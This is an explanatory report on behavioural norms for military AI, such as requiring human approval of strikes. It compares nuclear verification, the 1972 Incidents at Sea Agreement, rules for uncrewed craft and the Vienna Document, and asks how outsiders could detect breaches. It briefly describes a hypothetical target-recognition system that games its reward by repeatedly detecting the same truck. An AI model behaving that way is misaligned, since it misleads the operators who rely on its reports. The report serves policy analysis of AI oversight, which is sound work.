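# Behavioural norms for military AI and the detection of departures from them

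## What a norm of conduct for military AI is, and how a breach could be seen

A behavioural norm for military AI is an agreed rule about how armed forces use artificial intelligence, as opposed to a limit on who may own the technology or how much they may have. Governments have started to state such norms for the most serious decisions. In November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

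Suppose that two rivals go further, and each promises that a human will approve every major attack. Each wants to know whether the other keeps the promise, because a side that lets software decide may be able to strike sooner, and a government that suspects its rival of doing so has a motive to do the same. But a missile does the same damage whether an officer approved the launch or a program released it on its own. Any evidence of who decided is in a headquarters that the rival cannot access.

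### Limits on possession and rules of conduct

Most of what governments know about checking each other's promises on weapons comes from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sorts the nuclear agreements into treaties that bar states from acquiring the weapons, American–Soviet (later American–Russian) treaties that cap their number or type, and bans on testing. The first two kinds limit possession, and inspectors verify them largely by checking inventories. A state declares where its uranium, plutonium or missiles are, and the other side or an international agency checks that everything declared is there and that nothing has gone missing. This is easier because uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation.

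A nuclear test ban is a norm of conduct because it lets a state keep its bombs but forbids it to set them off. Baker reports no clear case of a violation. Checking is comparatively easy because a nuclear explosion produces acoustic waves and airborne particles that a network of about 300 sensor stations can detect from far away. Rules about conduct are therefore not inherently harder to verify than rules about possession. The difficulty depends on whether the conduct leaves a trace outside the country, and a decision inside a command post usually leaves none.

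Agreements also differ in how much checking they involve. A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes a state's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, gives older examples: crisis lines between capitals, invitations to watch military exercises, and peacetime rules for how rival navies behave when they meet. Such measures take less bargaining than a treaty, and governments stake less of their credibility on them. Governments can also amend or discard them as the technology changes, but a step that a government can drop at will is weak evidence of what it will do in a crisis.

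Verified arms control adds to confidence-building measures a binding obligation and an agreed way to gather and judge evidence of whether each party complies. The two overlap. The United Nations list of confidence-building measures that Shoker and colleagues follow has a heading for observation and verification, and their historical examples include on-site monitoring. States can therefore begin with voluntary measures and add checks later. This is roughly what happened with nuclear weapons, where Baker found that all of the strongest verification systems had followed weaker ones.

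### Conduct, procedure and the properties of a system

A norm for military AI can govern outward conduct, the procedure people follow to make decisions, or the properties of the system itself. A rival is much less likely to see a breach of the second kind than of the first, and much less likely again to see a breach of the third.

A rule on outward conduct might forbid uncrewed aircraft from crossing a neighbour's border. The neighbour's radar operators can track a crossing equally well whether a remote pilot or a neural network is steering.

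A rule on procedure concerns who approved a strike, what information they had and how much time they had to think. One such rule is human control, the requirement that a person makes a given decision or can effectively stop it, though states define it differently. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) list standard operating procedures, logbooks and after-action reviews among the instruments armed forces already use to record and shape such decisions. These serve the force's own commanders. Persi Paoli and Afina accept that states may not publish their doctrine on AI and suggest that they release a short unclassified version instead. A rival could learn the intended procedure from that version, but not whether anyone followed it for a particular strike.

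Rules on a system's properties concern what a model would do, including in circumstances that have never arisen. Baker gives two examples without endorsing either. One would require developers to stop training a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reached a set level. The other would require them to train any large model for an autonomous weapon in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. A rival could have every radar track and approval log and still not know what the model would do. The owner may not know either, because of how engineers build these systems.

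### The systems, and what militaries do with them

A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data, so no written list of instructions states what it will do. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a gap between the "design specification", which is what the builders put into the system, and the "revealed specification", which is what it does in use. In her hypothetical example, a target-recognition system rewarded for each military truck it detects may learn to circle a small area and detect the same truck repeatedly. A model trained on thousands of pictures of ships may also fail to recognise one in unfamiliar weather. Engineers catch many such faults in training, but Puscas thinks it impractical to assume that they can catch them all. She notes, however, that an engineer may be unable to formally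 specify the neural network that spots obstacles for a car but can still specify precisely what the car's emergency braking must do. By the same reasoning, a norm could require that no weapon fires without a person's authorisation, whatever the network behind the target list has learned, and that may be one attraction of writing norms about procedure.

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools and software built around it. Familiar commercial examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. These systems are built on what Shoker and colleagues call foundation models, which learn from vast amounts of data and which developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Deployment means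 putting any such system to real use with a given task, set of tools, data and operators. The distinction between a model and its deployment matters for norms because the same model can summarise supply reports in one deployment and rank targets in another.

US military uses of AI in 2026 range from office work to air war. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) gives the stated purposes of putting frontier AI on classified networks as situational understanding, data synthesis and decision support. The Pentagon also runs a general platform, GenAI.mil, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By the Pentagon's own count, the platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The agent count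 may include rather simple things, since an official with access told Vincent that it was impossible to build agents there (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Targeting is the use that bears most directly on a human-approval norm. The Maven Smart System, a platform the Pentagon developed with the software company Palantir, combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, its workflows let American forces deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer reported in Gungor (2026), *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the joint American and Israeli total at more than 1,000 targets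 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month, an average of about 430 a day. A norm that covered only "major" attacks would apply to fewer of them, but how many fewer would depend on how "major" was defined.

Far less is public about China's operational use of military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. This is one analyst's judgement of what the Chinese military is aiming for and does not establish what it has fielded.

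### What an outsider needs in order to detect a breach

Detection starts from a baseline, the pattern of activity that counts as normal, which a state can declare or observers can infer. An anomaly is an observed departure from the baseline and is not necessarily a breach of a norm. In nuclear arms control, states mostly declare the baseline. Baker argues that even false declarations are useful, because a government that has to give details has to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. A rival would need to know about many bases to disprove a Russian figure for the country's total number of long-range missiles, but if Russia reports the number at each base, a visit to one base can be enough.

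No comparable declaration exists for the approval of strikes in the Iran war, and without one the tempo of the campaign is hard to interpret. A single officer approving all 13,000 targets, working around the clock for 30 days, would have had a little over three minutes for each, which would make human approval a formality. If fifty officers had shared the work, each would have had about nine targets a day, and approval might have been more than a formality. An outsider who knows the number of strikes but not the number of approvers can't tell which case is closer to the truth, so a declaration would need to include facts such as the number of approvers.

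The outsider also needs a signal it can observe. The classic source is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, used without the other side's help. Baker uses the term somewhat more narrowly and lists intercepted communications separately. Satellites help states count missiles and look for secret facilities, and radar picks up missile tests. Several nuclear treaties forbid the parties to interfere with these instruments, for instance by jamming a satellite or throwing nets over mobile missiles. All these instruments work best on large objects and energetic events. To learn what happens in an office, governments depend on spies, whistleblowers, intercepts and whatever the other side publishes.

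Iran's case against the United States shows how much an accusation can depend on published information. On 24 November 2026 its envoy Gholamhossein Darzi spoke to the UN Security Council about American use of AI in the war. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reported the speech with evident sympathy. Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı* lists his evidence as press reports, a statement by the American regional commander and a sworn court filing by the Pentagon. American officials had made two of these public, and Darzi cited nothing from Iran's own sensors. The filing came about by chance. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI over the gas turbines at one of its data centres, and government lawyers defending the turbines argued that the military needs the AI, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*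 (2026). A country whose courts and newspapers disclose less would leave fewer such traces. Even these unusually rich disclosures establish only that the United States used AI in targeting, which no one disputes, and not who approved what.

A breach can be hard to tell from an accident. Puscas describes a surveillance drone whose navigation fails over cluttered terrain and which strays across a tense border. The neighbour's radar operators have a good signal, but the track looks the same as a deliberate probe. Shoker and colleagues, following earlier work by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, distinguish accidents, in which an AI system malfunctions, from inadvertent escalation, in which leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and so make a situation worse. Their third category is unintentional conflict, in which uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave stops states from signalling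 clearly to each other. A rival would have trouble telling which category a real event belonged to.

Breaches of a procedural rule are even harder to detect, because the outcome of a strike may not show whether the procedure was followed. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays officials' accounts of a Pentagon investigation that has not been fully released. The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. Compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems then made the error harder to catch. The American commander said that humans kept the final authority over targets,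 and the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack. If humans did make the final decision, the strike was a disaster that did not breach a promise of human approval. A strike that software launched without human approval would break that promise, but if it hit a real military target, outsiders would have no reason to investigate.

The last requirement is attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event and whether it was ordered, accidental or unauthorised. In an open war, nobody doubts which state fired, but it can be unclear which unit, officer or model was responsible. For example, the sworn statement on Maven credited a version of Grok, while Geo News also reported that Claude had powered the targeting programme at first and that the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. Nobody could work out from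 those accounts which model had handled which target. The accuser also has to persuade third parties, but satellite images can be ambiguous, as Baker points out, and documents from an intelligence agency might be forgeries. Some nuclear agreements therefore allow challenge inspections, which are visits to nearly any place on a state's territory, to settle suspicions that neither side can prove or dispel from a distance.

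### How many checks are enough

Suppose now that a state did let inspectors look at some of its decisions. Nuclear inspectors often choose what to examine at random, which saves effort and stops the inspected state from hiding a violation among items that it knows nobody will open. The arithmetic behind this is short. Let f be the fraction of events that are breaches. A single random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one breach is therefore

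1 − (1 − f)^n.

If one event in a thousand is a breach (f = 0.1%) and inspectors make 3,000 checks, the chance that they find at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. With 1,000 checks it is 63%, and with 300 it is 26%. In general, a 95% chance of finding a breach takes about 3/f checks.

In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, a breach rate of 0.1% means 13 strikes without human approval, and 3,000 checks means reviewing almost one strike in four, which is a heavy but not absurd burden. If there were only one breach among the 13,000 strikes, the same 3,000 checks would have just a 23% chance of finding it. Random checks detect repeated breaches much more reliably than isolated ones, so a state that finds nothing in 3,000 checks can reasonably conclude that its rival does not routinely let software decide. It can't rule out a single breach, which may be all that matters for the gravest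 decisions.

The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise every breach they examine and the sampling frame, the full set of events from which they draw their checks, is complete. If they recognise only half the breaches, the 95% falls to 78%. If the frame is incomplete, nobody checks what lies outside it. This second condition has failed in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, long worked under agreements that concentrated on the facilities states had declared, and Baker records that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. More visits to the declared sites would not have helped, because there were no breaches inside the frame, and the formula then gives a zero chance of detection for any n.

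The inspected state writes its own log of approvals, but a rival could partly check the log for strikes. Explosions are visible from orbit, so the rival could count them and compare the total with the number of entries. Cyberattacks can't be counted this way, and even a complete log can be false about who decided. A state at war also seems very unlikely to open such a log to anyone.

### How many alarms are real

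Without access to records, a state has to rely on warning signs, such as an unusually short interval between detecting a target and striking it. Any such sign will sometimes appear when nothing is wrong. Suppose one event in 1,000 is a breach, and an indicator flags 90% of breaches and 5% of innocent events. These rates are illustrative and probably generous. The indicator would be expected to raise 0.9 true alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of 999), so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

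The result depends much more on how common breaches are than on the quality of the indicator:

| Breaches in 1,000 events | True alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

A state that accused its rival at every alarm would, in the first row, be wrong about 98 times in 100. After a few such accusations, other governments would stop listening, and the rival could dismiss even a true one. Raising the threshold for an alarm helps only up to a point. If a stricter indicator cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but caught only half of the breaches, a third of its alarms would be real. Adding a second source works better. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about a quarter of the events that both sources flag are real. Independence is a strong assumption,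 though, because two satellites that photograph the same well-hidden site will tend to miss the same thing.

Even one chance in four is weak grounds for a public accusation, so a sensible government would respond to an alarm by asking for an explanation or an inspection, and would make an accusation only once it had evidence of another kind. The same caution applies to random checks. If inspectors judged each of their 3,000 cases by a sign with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would get about 150 false alarms along with two or three real ones. The 95% is useful only if they can open the file on each suspect case and find out who gave the approval.

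## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and rules for uncrewed systems

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how the two hostile navies should behave when they met, but did not limit either side's ships or weapons. A crew could usually see for itself when the other side broke the rules. Russia took over the agreement from the Soviet Union, and officers of the two navies were still meeting in Moscow for the annual review in May 2021, as McCurdy reported in *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* (2021).

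### Collisions, buzzing and mock attacks

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a navy that could operate far from home, and its crews began to interfere with American ships. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) describes two of the worst cases. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. A year later a Soviet patrol bomber made a low pass over the carrier USS Essex, then flew too low on a second run and crashed into the sea, killing everyone on the plane. Crews on both sides also aimed guns, missile launchers and fire-control radars at each other and shone searchlights onto each other's bridges.

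Some of the harassment was a political signal, and some was a way to find out how the other side's crews and equipment would react. Chai also reports the view that much of it came from "peppery ship captains" acting on their own authority. An American admiral could therefore know what a Soviet destroyer had done without knowing whether anyone in Moscow had wanted it. The fear was that a commander on the spot would guess wrong and open fire.

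The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval officers did most of the negotiating. According to a history by the Federation of American Scientists, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the 1972 Moscow summit.

### What the agreement requires

The agreement's main provisions, set out in Raynova's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016), mostly concern how ships move. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations or hinder ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may spy on another, but only from a distance that avoids any risk of collision. Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with "the greatest caution and prudence" and may not perform aerobatics over ships.

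The agreement also bans mock attacks. Crews may not point guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards its ships or shine lights on their bridges. A 1973 protocol extended protection to non-military ships.

Other provisions make each side's intentions clearer to the other. Crews announce their manoeuvres with the standard international signals, and in 1974 the two navies added their own table of coded signals, which can be sent by flag, flashing light or radio. Each side must give notice of activities that endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead, through the usual radio warnings to mariners.

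The agreement has two large gaps. First, it does not define "well clear" in metres. A U.S. Naval Institute history records that the negotiators settled for general descriptions of conduct and left open the possibility of returning to fixed distances, which a joint committee was then assigned to study. A fixed distance would have made breaches easier to prove, but captains would also have known exactly how close they could go. Second, the agreement covers submarines only on the surface, and the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the lack of rules for submarines meeting other submarines to American insistence.

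### The yearly review

The two navies handle complaints between themselves. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its own commanders, sets out the American procedure. A ship reports a suspected violation by message, so that naval staff can raise it promptly with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. A detailed report with evidence follows within 15 working days, for use at the annual meeting. Commanders must also file these reports when Russia accuses an American ship. The instruction stresses that these exchanges are not diplomatic protests, which go through other channels.

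The procedure came under strain in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the USS Harlan County went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea and reported six violations in eight days, then two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then treat the agreement as broken, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went, declined the lavish entertainment and presented their complaints, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

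### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

The available counts suggest that incidents fell sharply after the agreement. Chai gives more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. The later figure comes from John Lehman, then the US Navy Secretary, who credited the agreement with the improvement. Chai takes it from an older article that quotes press reports.

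"Potentially dangerous" sounds broader than "serious", in which case the real fall was larger than 60%, but neither label is defined. The totals also don't account for how often the two navies met, so the fall could reflect fewer encounters rather than better behaviour. Soviet captains had also gained experience of the open ocean since the 1960s, and relations between the two governments were better for part of the 1970s. The totals don't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the agreement.

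Incident counts also depend on officers filing reports, so a low count may partly reflect under-reporting. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a message to the whole fleet, complained that commanders were under-reporting incidents with Russia and so weakening the American position at the annual talks. Commanders had been assessing encounters under separate criteria, and an encounter judged "safe and professional" under those criteria could still break the 1972 rules.

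Lehman's account of particular complaints is one official's word, but it is better evidence than the totals because it links specific complaints to specific changes. As Winkler reports it, when a type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets also complained about how American pilots joined up on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

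### Why breaches were easy to see

According to Chai, the negotiators did not discuss verification. They had little need to, because the victim of a breach was always present and usually had a camera. Each side brought photographs, charts and navigation logs to the annual meeting, where a false account could be checked against the other crew's records, and the side at fault usually admitted it.

According to the U.S. Navy instruction, video is by far the most convincing evidence, and it should show part of the filming ship in the foreground to give a sense of distance. Close-ups taken for intelligence purposes are of little use on their own. A ship's wake helps because it shows where the ship has just been. To prove that a gun crew was tracking them, sailors have to record both the weapon's movement and the relative motion of their own ship.

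The rules also rarely required proof of intent. Of the five acts that the instruction lists as prohibited, only interference with communications includes the word "intentionally". Shining a searchlight onto a ship's bridge is a breach whether the captain ordered it or a sailor acted alone. The two navies could therefore agree that a breach had occurred before they agreed on who was to blame. Repeated breaches made blame easier to assign, because one reckless pass could be a pilot's own decision, but the same manoeuvre by many crews over a year suggested orders.

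Some breaches are hard to document even at sea. The 2022 fleet message gives the example of a simulated attack from beyond visual range, which leaves nothing to film.

### The US–China rules

The United States and China have similar arrangements on paper. In 1998 they agreed to hold regular consultations on maritime safety. In 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of the region's navies, produced the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, and the two countries signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for encounters in the air and at sea. Tom Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) notes that both 2014 texts draw heavily on existing collision rules and signals. The memorandum cites the code as a source of guidance on behaviour, and the code already mentions uncrewed aircraft.

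The results have been worse. In April 2001, with the consultation agreement in place, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Shugart finds that Chinese warships have since come close enough to American ships to risk collision on several occasions, contrary to the international collision regulations and despite the memorandum. He cites reports of a near-collision in the South China Sea in 2018 and an unsafe pass in the Taiwan Strait in 2023.

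The American crews saw the ships coming, so poor visibility does not explain these failures. Shugart's first explanation is that Beijing is likely to believe an encounter took place in its own waters or airspace. Even the most exact record of positions would therefore not settle who was in the wrong. He also thinks that Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, and so tends to withhold them when relations are bad. The US Navy nearly withheld contacts itself in 1980, but decided to go to Moscow.

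Some American critics oppose a closer copy of the 1972 agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that existing rules already suffice and that a special accord would flatter the Chinese navy by treating it as an equal. The first point has some force, because captains who ignore the existing rules seem unlikely to obey another set with the same content. But a rule that people break can still limit the damage. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops clashed in 2020 they fought mostly with fists and clubs. Several soldiers still died, and Shugart reports that both sides now regularly violate the agreements.

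### Proposals for autonomous and uncrewed systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They draw on the history of ships, which have always operated far from their commanders. From the 12th century onwards, maritime prize law regulated which vessels a warship or licensed privateer could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and what happened to captured crews. An autonomous craft may similarly have to act for hours without contact with its owners. Under the proposal, states would agree on how such craft behave when they meet, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult each other after incidents, possibly over a hotline.

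They accept that nobody can inspect a craft's programming from outside. A rule about its movements avoids this problem because other crews can watch them. Ideally, they add, breaking the rule would also be against a state's own interest. One candidate is a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous craft fire only if fired on. If every navy adopted it and believed the others had too, no craft would start a fight. But a crew can confirm the posture only by shooting at a craft or waiting to see whether it shoots first. The rule therefore concerns a hidden property of the system, even though it looks like a rule about conduct.

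Horowitz and Scharre also give a historical warning. The old prize rules required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to attack. In the First World War the advantage of ignoring the rules was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

Shugart's later proposals cover both remotely piloted and autonomous craft, which he considers almost impossible to tell apart because the difference lies mostly in software. He recommends that Washington begin with a unilateral declaration, coordinated with allies that have signed the 2014 code, then negotiate small additions to the US–China rules, and only afterwards seek a fuller agreement. The fuller version would

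- set radio frequencies on which crews can talk to the operators of uncrewed craft,
- forbid blinding a craft's navigation sensors or disrupting its control links,
- require uncrewed aircraft to minimise the hazard to other aircraft, and
- ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft.

Either side could suspend any of these measures except the nuclear ban for as long as it liked, including in a crisis, when they would matter most. The nuclear ban is more binding but harder to check than the others. Shugart acknowledges that outsiders cannot readily verify whether an uncrewed craft is carrying a nuclear weapon.

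In May 2021 Britain and Russia signed amendments to their 1986 incidents agreement, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published as *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021). One amendment deletes the word "manned" from the first article, apparently to bring uncrewed craft under the rules. Another requires ships to make contact when they come within 20 cables (about 3.7 kilometres) of each other by day, or 30 cables (about 5.6 kilometres) at night or in poor visibility. The protocol was not yet in force when the British government presented it to Parliament that June. As of early 2024, the International Maritime Organization planned to issue voluntary guidance on autonomous civilian ships in 2025 and make it mandatory in 2028.

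### One encounter, step by step

Suppose a warship's radar operator picks up a small uncrewed vessel six nautical miles away. The two are closing at 30 knots, or one mile every two minutes, so they could meet in twelve minutes. After three minutes the range is down to 4.5 miles and the bearing has not changed, so the two are on course to collide. The warship's officers call on the radio and then signal by light. At two miles, the distance at which the British–Russian amendment would require ships to have made contact, four minutes remain and nobody has answered. At half a mile the vessel swings away and passes 200 metres astern.

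The crew now has a good record of what happened and almost none of why. The table sorts the facts largely by Shugart's division between what outsiders can and cannot readily verify:

| Question | Can the warship's crew answer it? |
|---|---|
| How close did the vessel come, and on what course? | Yes, from radar, video and the ship's log |
| Did it reply or signal before it turned? | Yes, from the radio record and lookouts |
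| Was it broadcasting its true position? | Yes, by comparing the broadcast with radar |
| Was it armed? | Sometimes, if the weapons are visible |
| Which state controlled it? | Not reliably, since several states may own the same model and contractors may operate it |
| Would it have fired if the warship had fired? | No |
| Did a person, a program or a fault choose the course? | No |

Several explanations fit the same track. A remote operator may have been testing how the warship would react. A program written to follow foreign warships may have worked as intended. A learned navigation system may have failed to recognise the warship until late, or the vessel may have lost its control link and continued on its last course.

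Under a rule like that of 1972, the vessel broke the rule by failing to keep well clear, whatever the cause. But the warship's captain has to decide whether to shoot before anyone can investigate, and the right response depends on the cause. A warning shot may persuade a remote operator to turn away, but it may have no effect on a vessel with a jammed rudder, and it could provoke a program that returns fire. Horowitz and Scharre raise the same difficulty about an autonomous system that opens fire, since its target cannot tell whether a government meant to send a message. They point out that human crews also depart from their orders, so autonomy worsens an ambiguity that already existed.

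After the encounter, only the owner can check whether anyone sent the vessel a command. If the owner says that the software malfunctioned, video from the warship cannot disprove it. Repetition is also weaker evidence of intent than it was with crewed ships. When several Soviet captains did the same thing, coincidence was an unlikely explanation. But if fifty vessels run the same navigation software, one fault can make all of them cut across warships in the same way, which looks like policy. An annual review could still address the problem, because the complaining navy does not need to know whether a bug or an order was responsible as long as the owner can fix the bug or withdraw the order. If the close passes continue after the owner has promised to end them, a malfunction becomes a less believable explanation.

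### The MQ-9 collision

In March 2023 a Russian jet interfered with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, and the drone crashed in international waters. The crewed aircraft created the danger, but the collision alone does not show whether its pilot meant to hit the drone or misjudged the distance while harassing it. Knowing that a human chose the course would answer only part of the warship captain's question in the example above, because people also make mistakes and exceed their orders.

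Shugart doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to violate one. One such measure, the 1972 agreement, was already in place. It applies to American and Russian military aircraft over waters beyond the territorial sea, though it may not protect drones. Raynova describes the texts of the various incidents-at-sea agreements as nearly identical, so the 1972 text may also contain the word "manned", which Britain and Russia agreed to delete from theirs. If it does, a Russian officer at the annual review could concede that the pilot flew dangerously but deny that he broke the agreement.

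Losing a drone is also less serious than losing a crew. Shugart suggests that in a crisis uncrewed craft could serve as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to act with less at stake, and he expects that governments might set the rules aside for that reason. The lower stakes could keep a clash from growing into a war, but they also make it more tempting to harass or destroy drones.

### Should a craft signal that it is autonomous?

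To reduce the captain's uncertainty, the craft could show whether a person is in control. Horowitz and Scharre discuss paint, lights, flags and radio broadcasts that would indicate its degree of autonomy. They compare these signals to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. A captain who knew nobody was steering the approaching vessel would be less likely to read its course as a threat from a government, and would not waste time waiting for a reply.

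A light that means "autonomous" is harder to verify than a fighter's missiles, which the other pilot can see. The light proves only that someone switched it on. Many craft also change modes during a mission, so an accurate signal could be out of date within a second. Horowitz and Scharre add that operators have sometimes had accidents because they misunderstood the automation of their own systems, and that a foreign crew would find it much harder to interpret. If that crew trusted a signal but misread it, the signal could be more dangerous than having none.

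Navies also have good reasons to hide how autonomous their craft are. If an enemy knows that a craft depends on a remote pilot, it knows that jamming the radio link may disable the craft. If the craft is autonomous, the enemy can approach it repeatedly from different directions to learn how its program reacts, which Shugart describes as a possible aim in its own right. A navy might also exaggerate its craft's autonomy so that others believe they will fire back automatically. Since both sides expect to disrupt each other's communications in a war, navies would probably be least willing to disclose the autonomy of the craft that most need to work alone.

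Signals about what a craft is about to do are more promising. Shugart recommends standard signals for uncrewed craft and a way to indicate loss of control. A vessel that broadcasts "turning to port" reveals little about its software, and a warship's crew can check within a minute whether it turns. A loss-of-control signal is easier to abuse, because an owner could use it to excuse a deliberate close pass. But a navy whose vessels reported losing control every time they met a foreign warship would have to explain that at the next review, and in the meantime other captains would at least know to keep clear.

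## The Vienna Document and its procedure for unusual military activities

The Vienna Document is an agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to tell each other about their armies and exercises. These states include Russia, the United States and nearly all of Europe. The agreement is politically binding but not a treaty. The first version dates from 1990, and the current one, OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), replaced the 1999 version.

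Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, navies complained about manoeuvres their crews had seen at close range. The Vienna Document deals mainly with armies on land, where a government may see troops gather near its border without knowing why. It gives that government the right to ask for an explanation and sets a deadline for the reply.

### From yearly data to a demand for an explanation

By 15 December each year, every state sends the others a list of its forces for the coming year. The list gives each formation's normal peacetime location, personnel and major weapons. States also exchange calendars of planned exercises.

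Larger exercises need a separate notice at least 42 days ahead, and for the largest the host must invite observers from all the other states. OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) gives the thresholds for troops as 9,000 and 13,000. Weapons can trigger the same duties, and reaching any one of these numbers is enough:

| Forces in one exercise | Notice required from | Observers required from |
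|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers (100 mm and above) | 250 | 250 |

The thresholds apply to forces under a single operational command, so a government can describe one large exercise as several small ones. If the troops involved get no advance warning of an exercise, the government has to give notice only when it begins. Governments also keep exercises just below the thresholds, or claim to. For Zapad 2017, a joint exercise with Russia, the Belarusian defence ministry announced about 12,700 participants, slightly below the number at which observers become compulsory.

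A state that doubts another's account can send up to four inspectors to an area of its choice for 48 hours. The host must answer the request within 24 hours, but no state has to accept more than three such inspections a year in total. States can also check the yearly data through evaluation visits to individual bases. Each year, a state must accept one visit for every 60 units it has declared, up to a maximum of 15.

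Chapter III of the document covers militarily significant "unusual and unscheduled activities" of forces "outside their normal peacetime locations", as quoted in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. A state worried by such activities first asks the other state to explain them, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the worried state, it can call a meeting between the two, again within 48 hours. After that, it can bring the matter to a joint meeting of all the members, who can recommend steps but cannot order any.

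### How declared data define "unusual"

The yearly data give states a baseline for judging which activities are unusual. Suppose a state has declared a brigade with 40 tanks at a base far from any border, and a satellite then photographs 40 tanks in a field near a neighbour's territory. The neighbour's analysts can check the declaration for a local garrison. If there is none, the tanks have come from somewhere else. If the calendar also lists no exercise in that area, the deployment is an anomaly, and the neighbour can ask a precise question about it. Without the declaration, the tanks might, for all the analysts knew, belong to a garrison that had been there for years.

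This baseline covers Russia only west of the Urals, so a brigade that arrived from Siberia would have no entry, although its arrival would itself be unusual. The list is also a yearly snapshot, and tanks that stay in place for a year start to look normal, so the next build-up can start from a higher level. Ukraine told the OSCE in February 2022 that Russia had announced a withdrawal the previous April but had left military hardware near the border.

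### Ukraine's questions and Russia's answers

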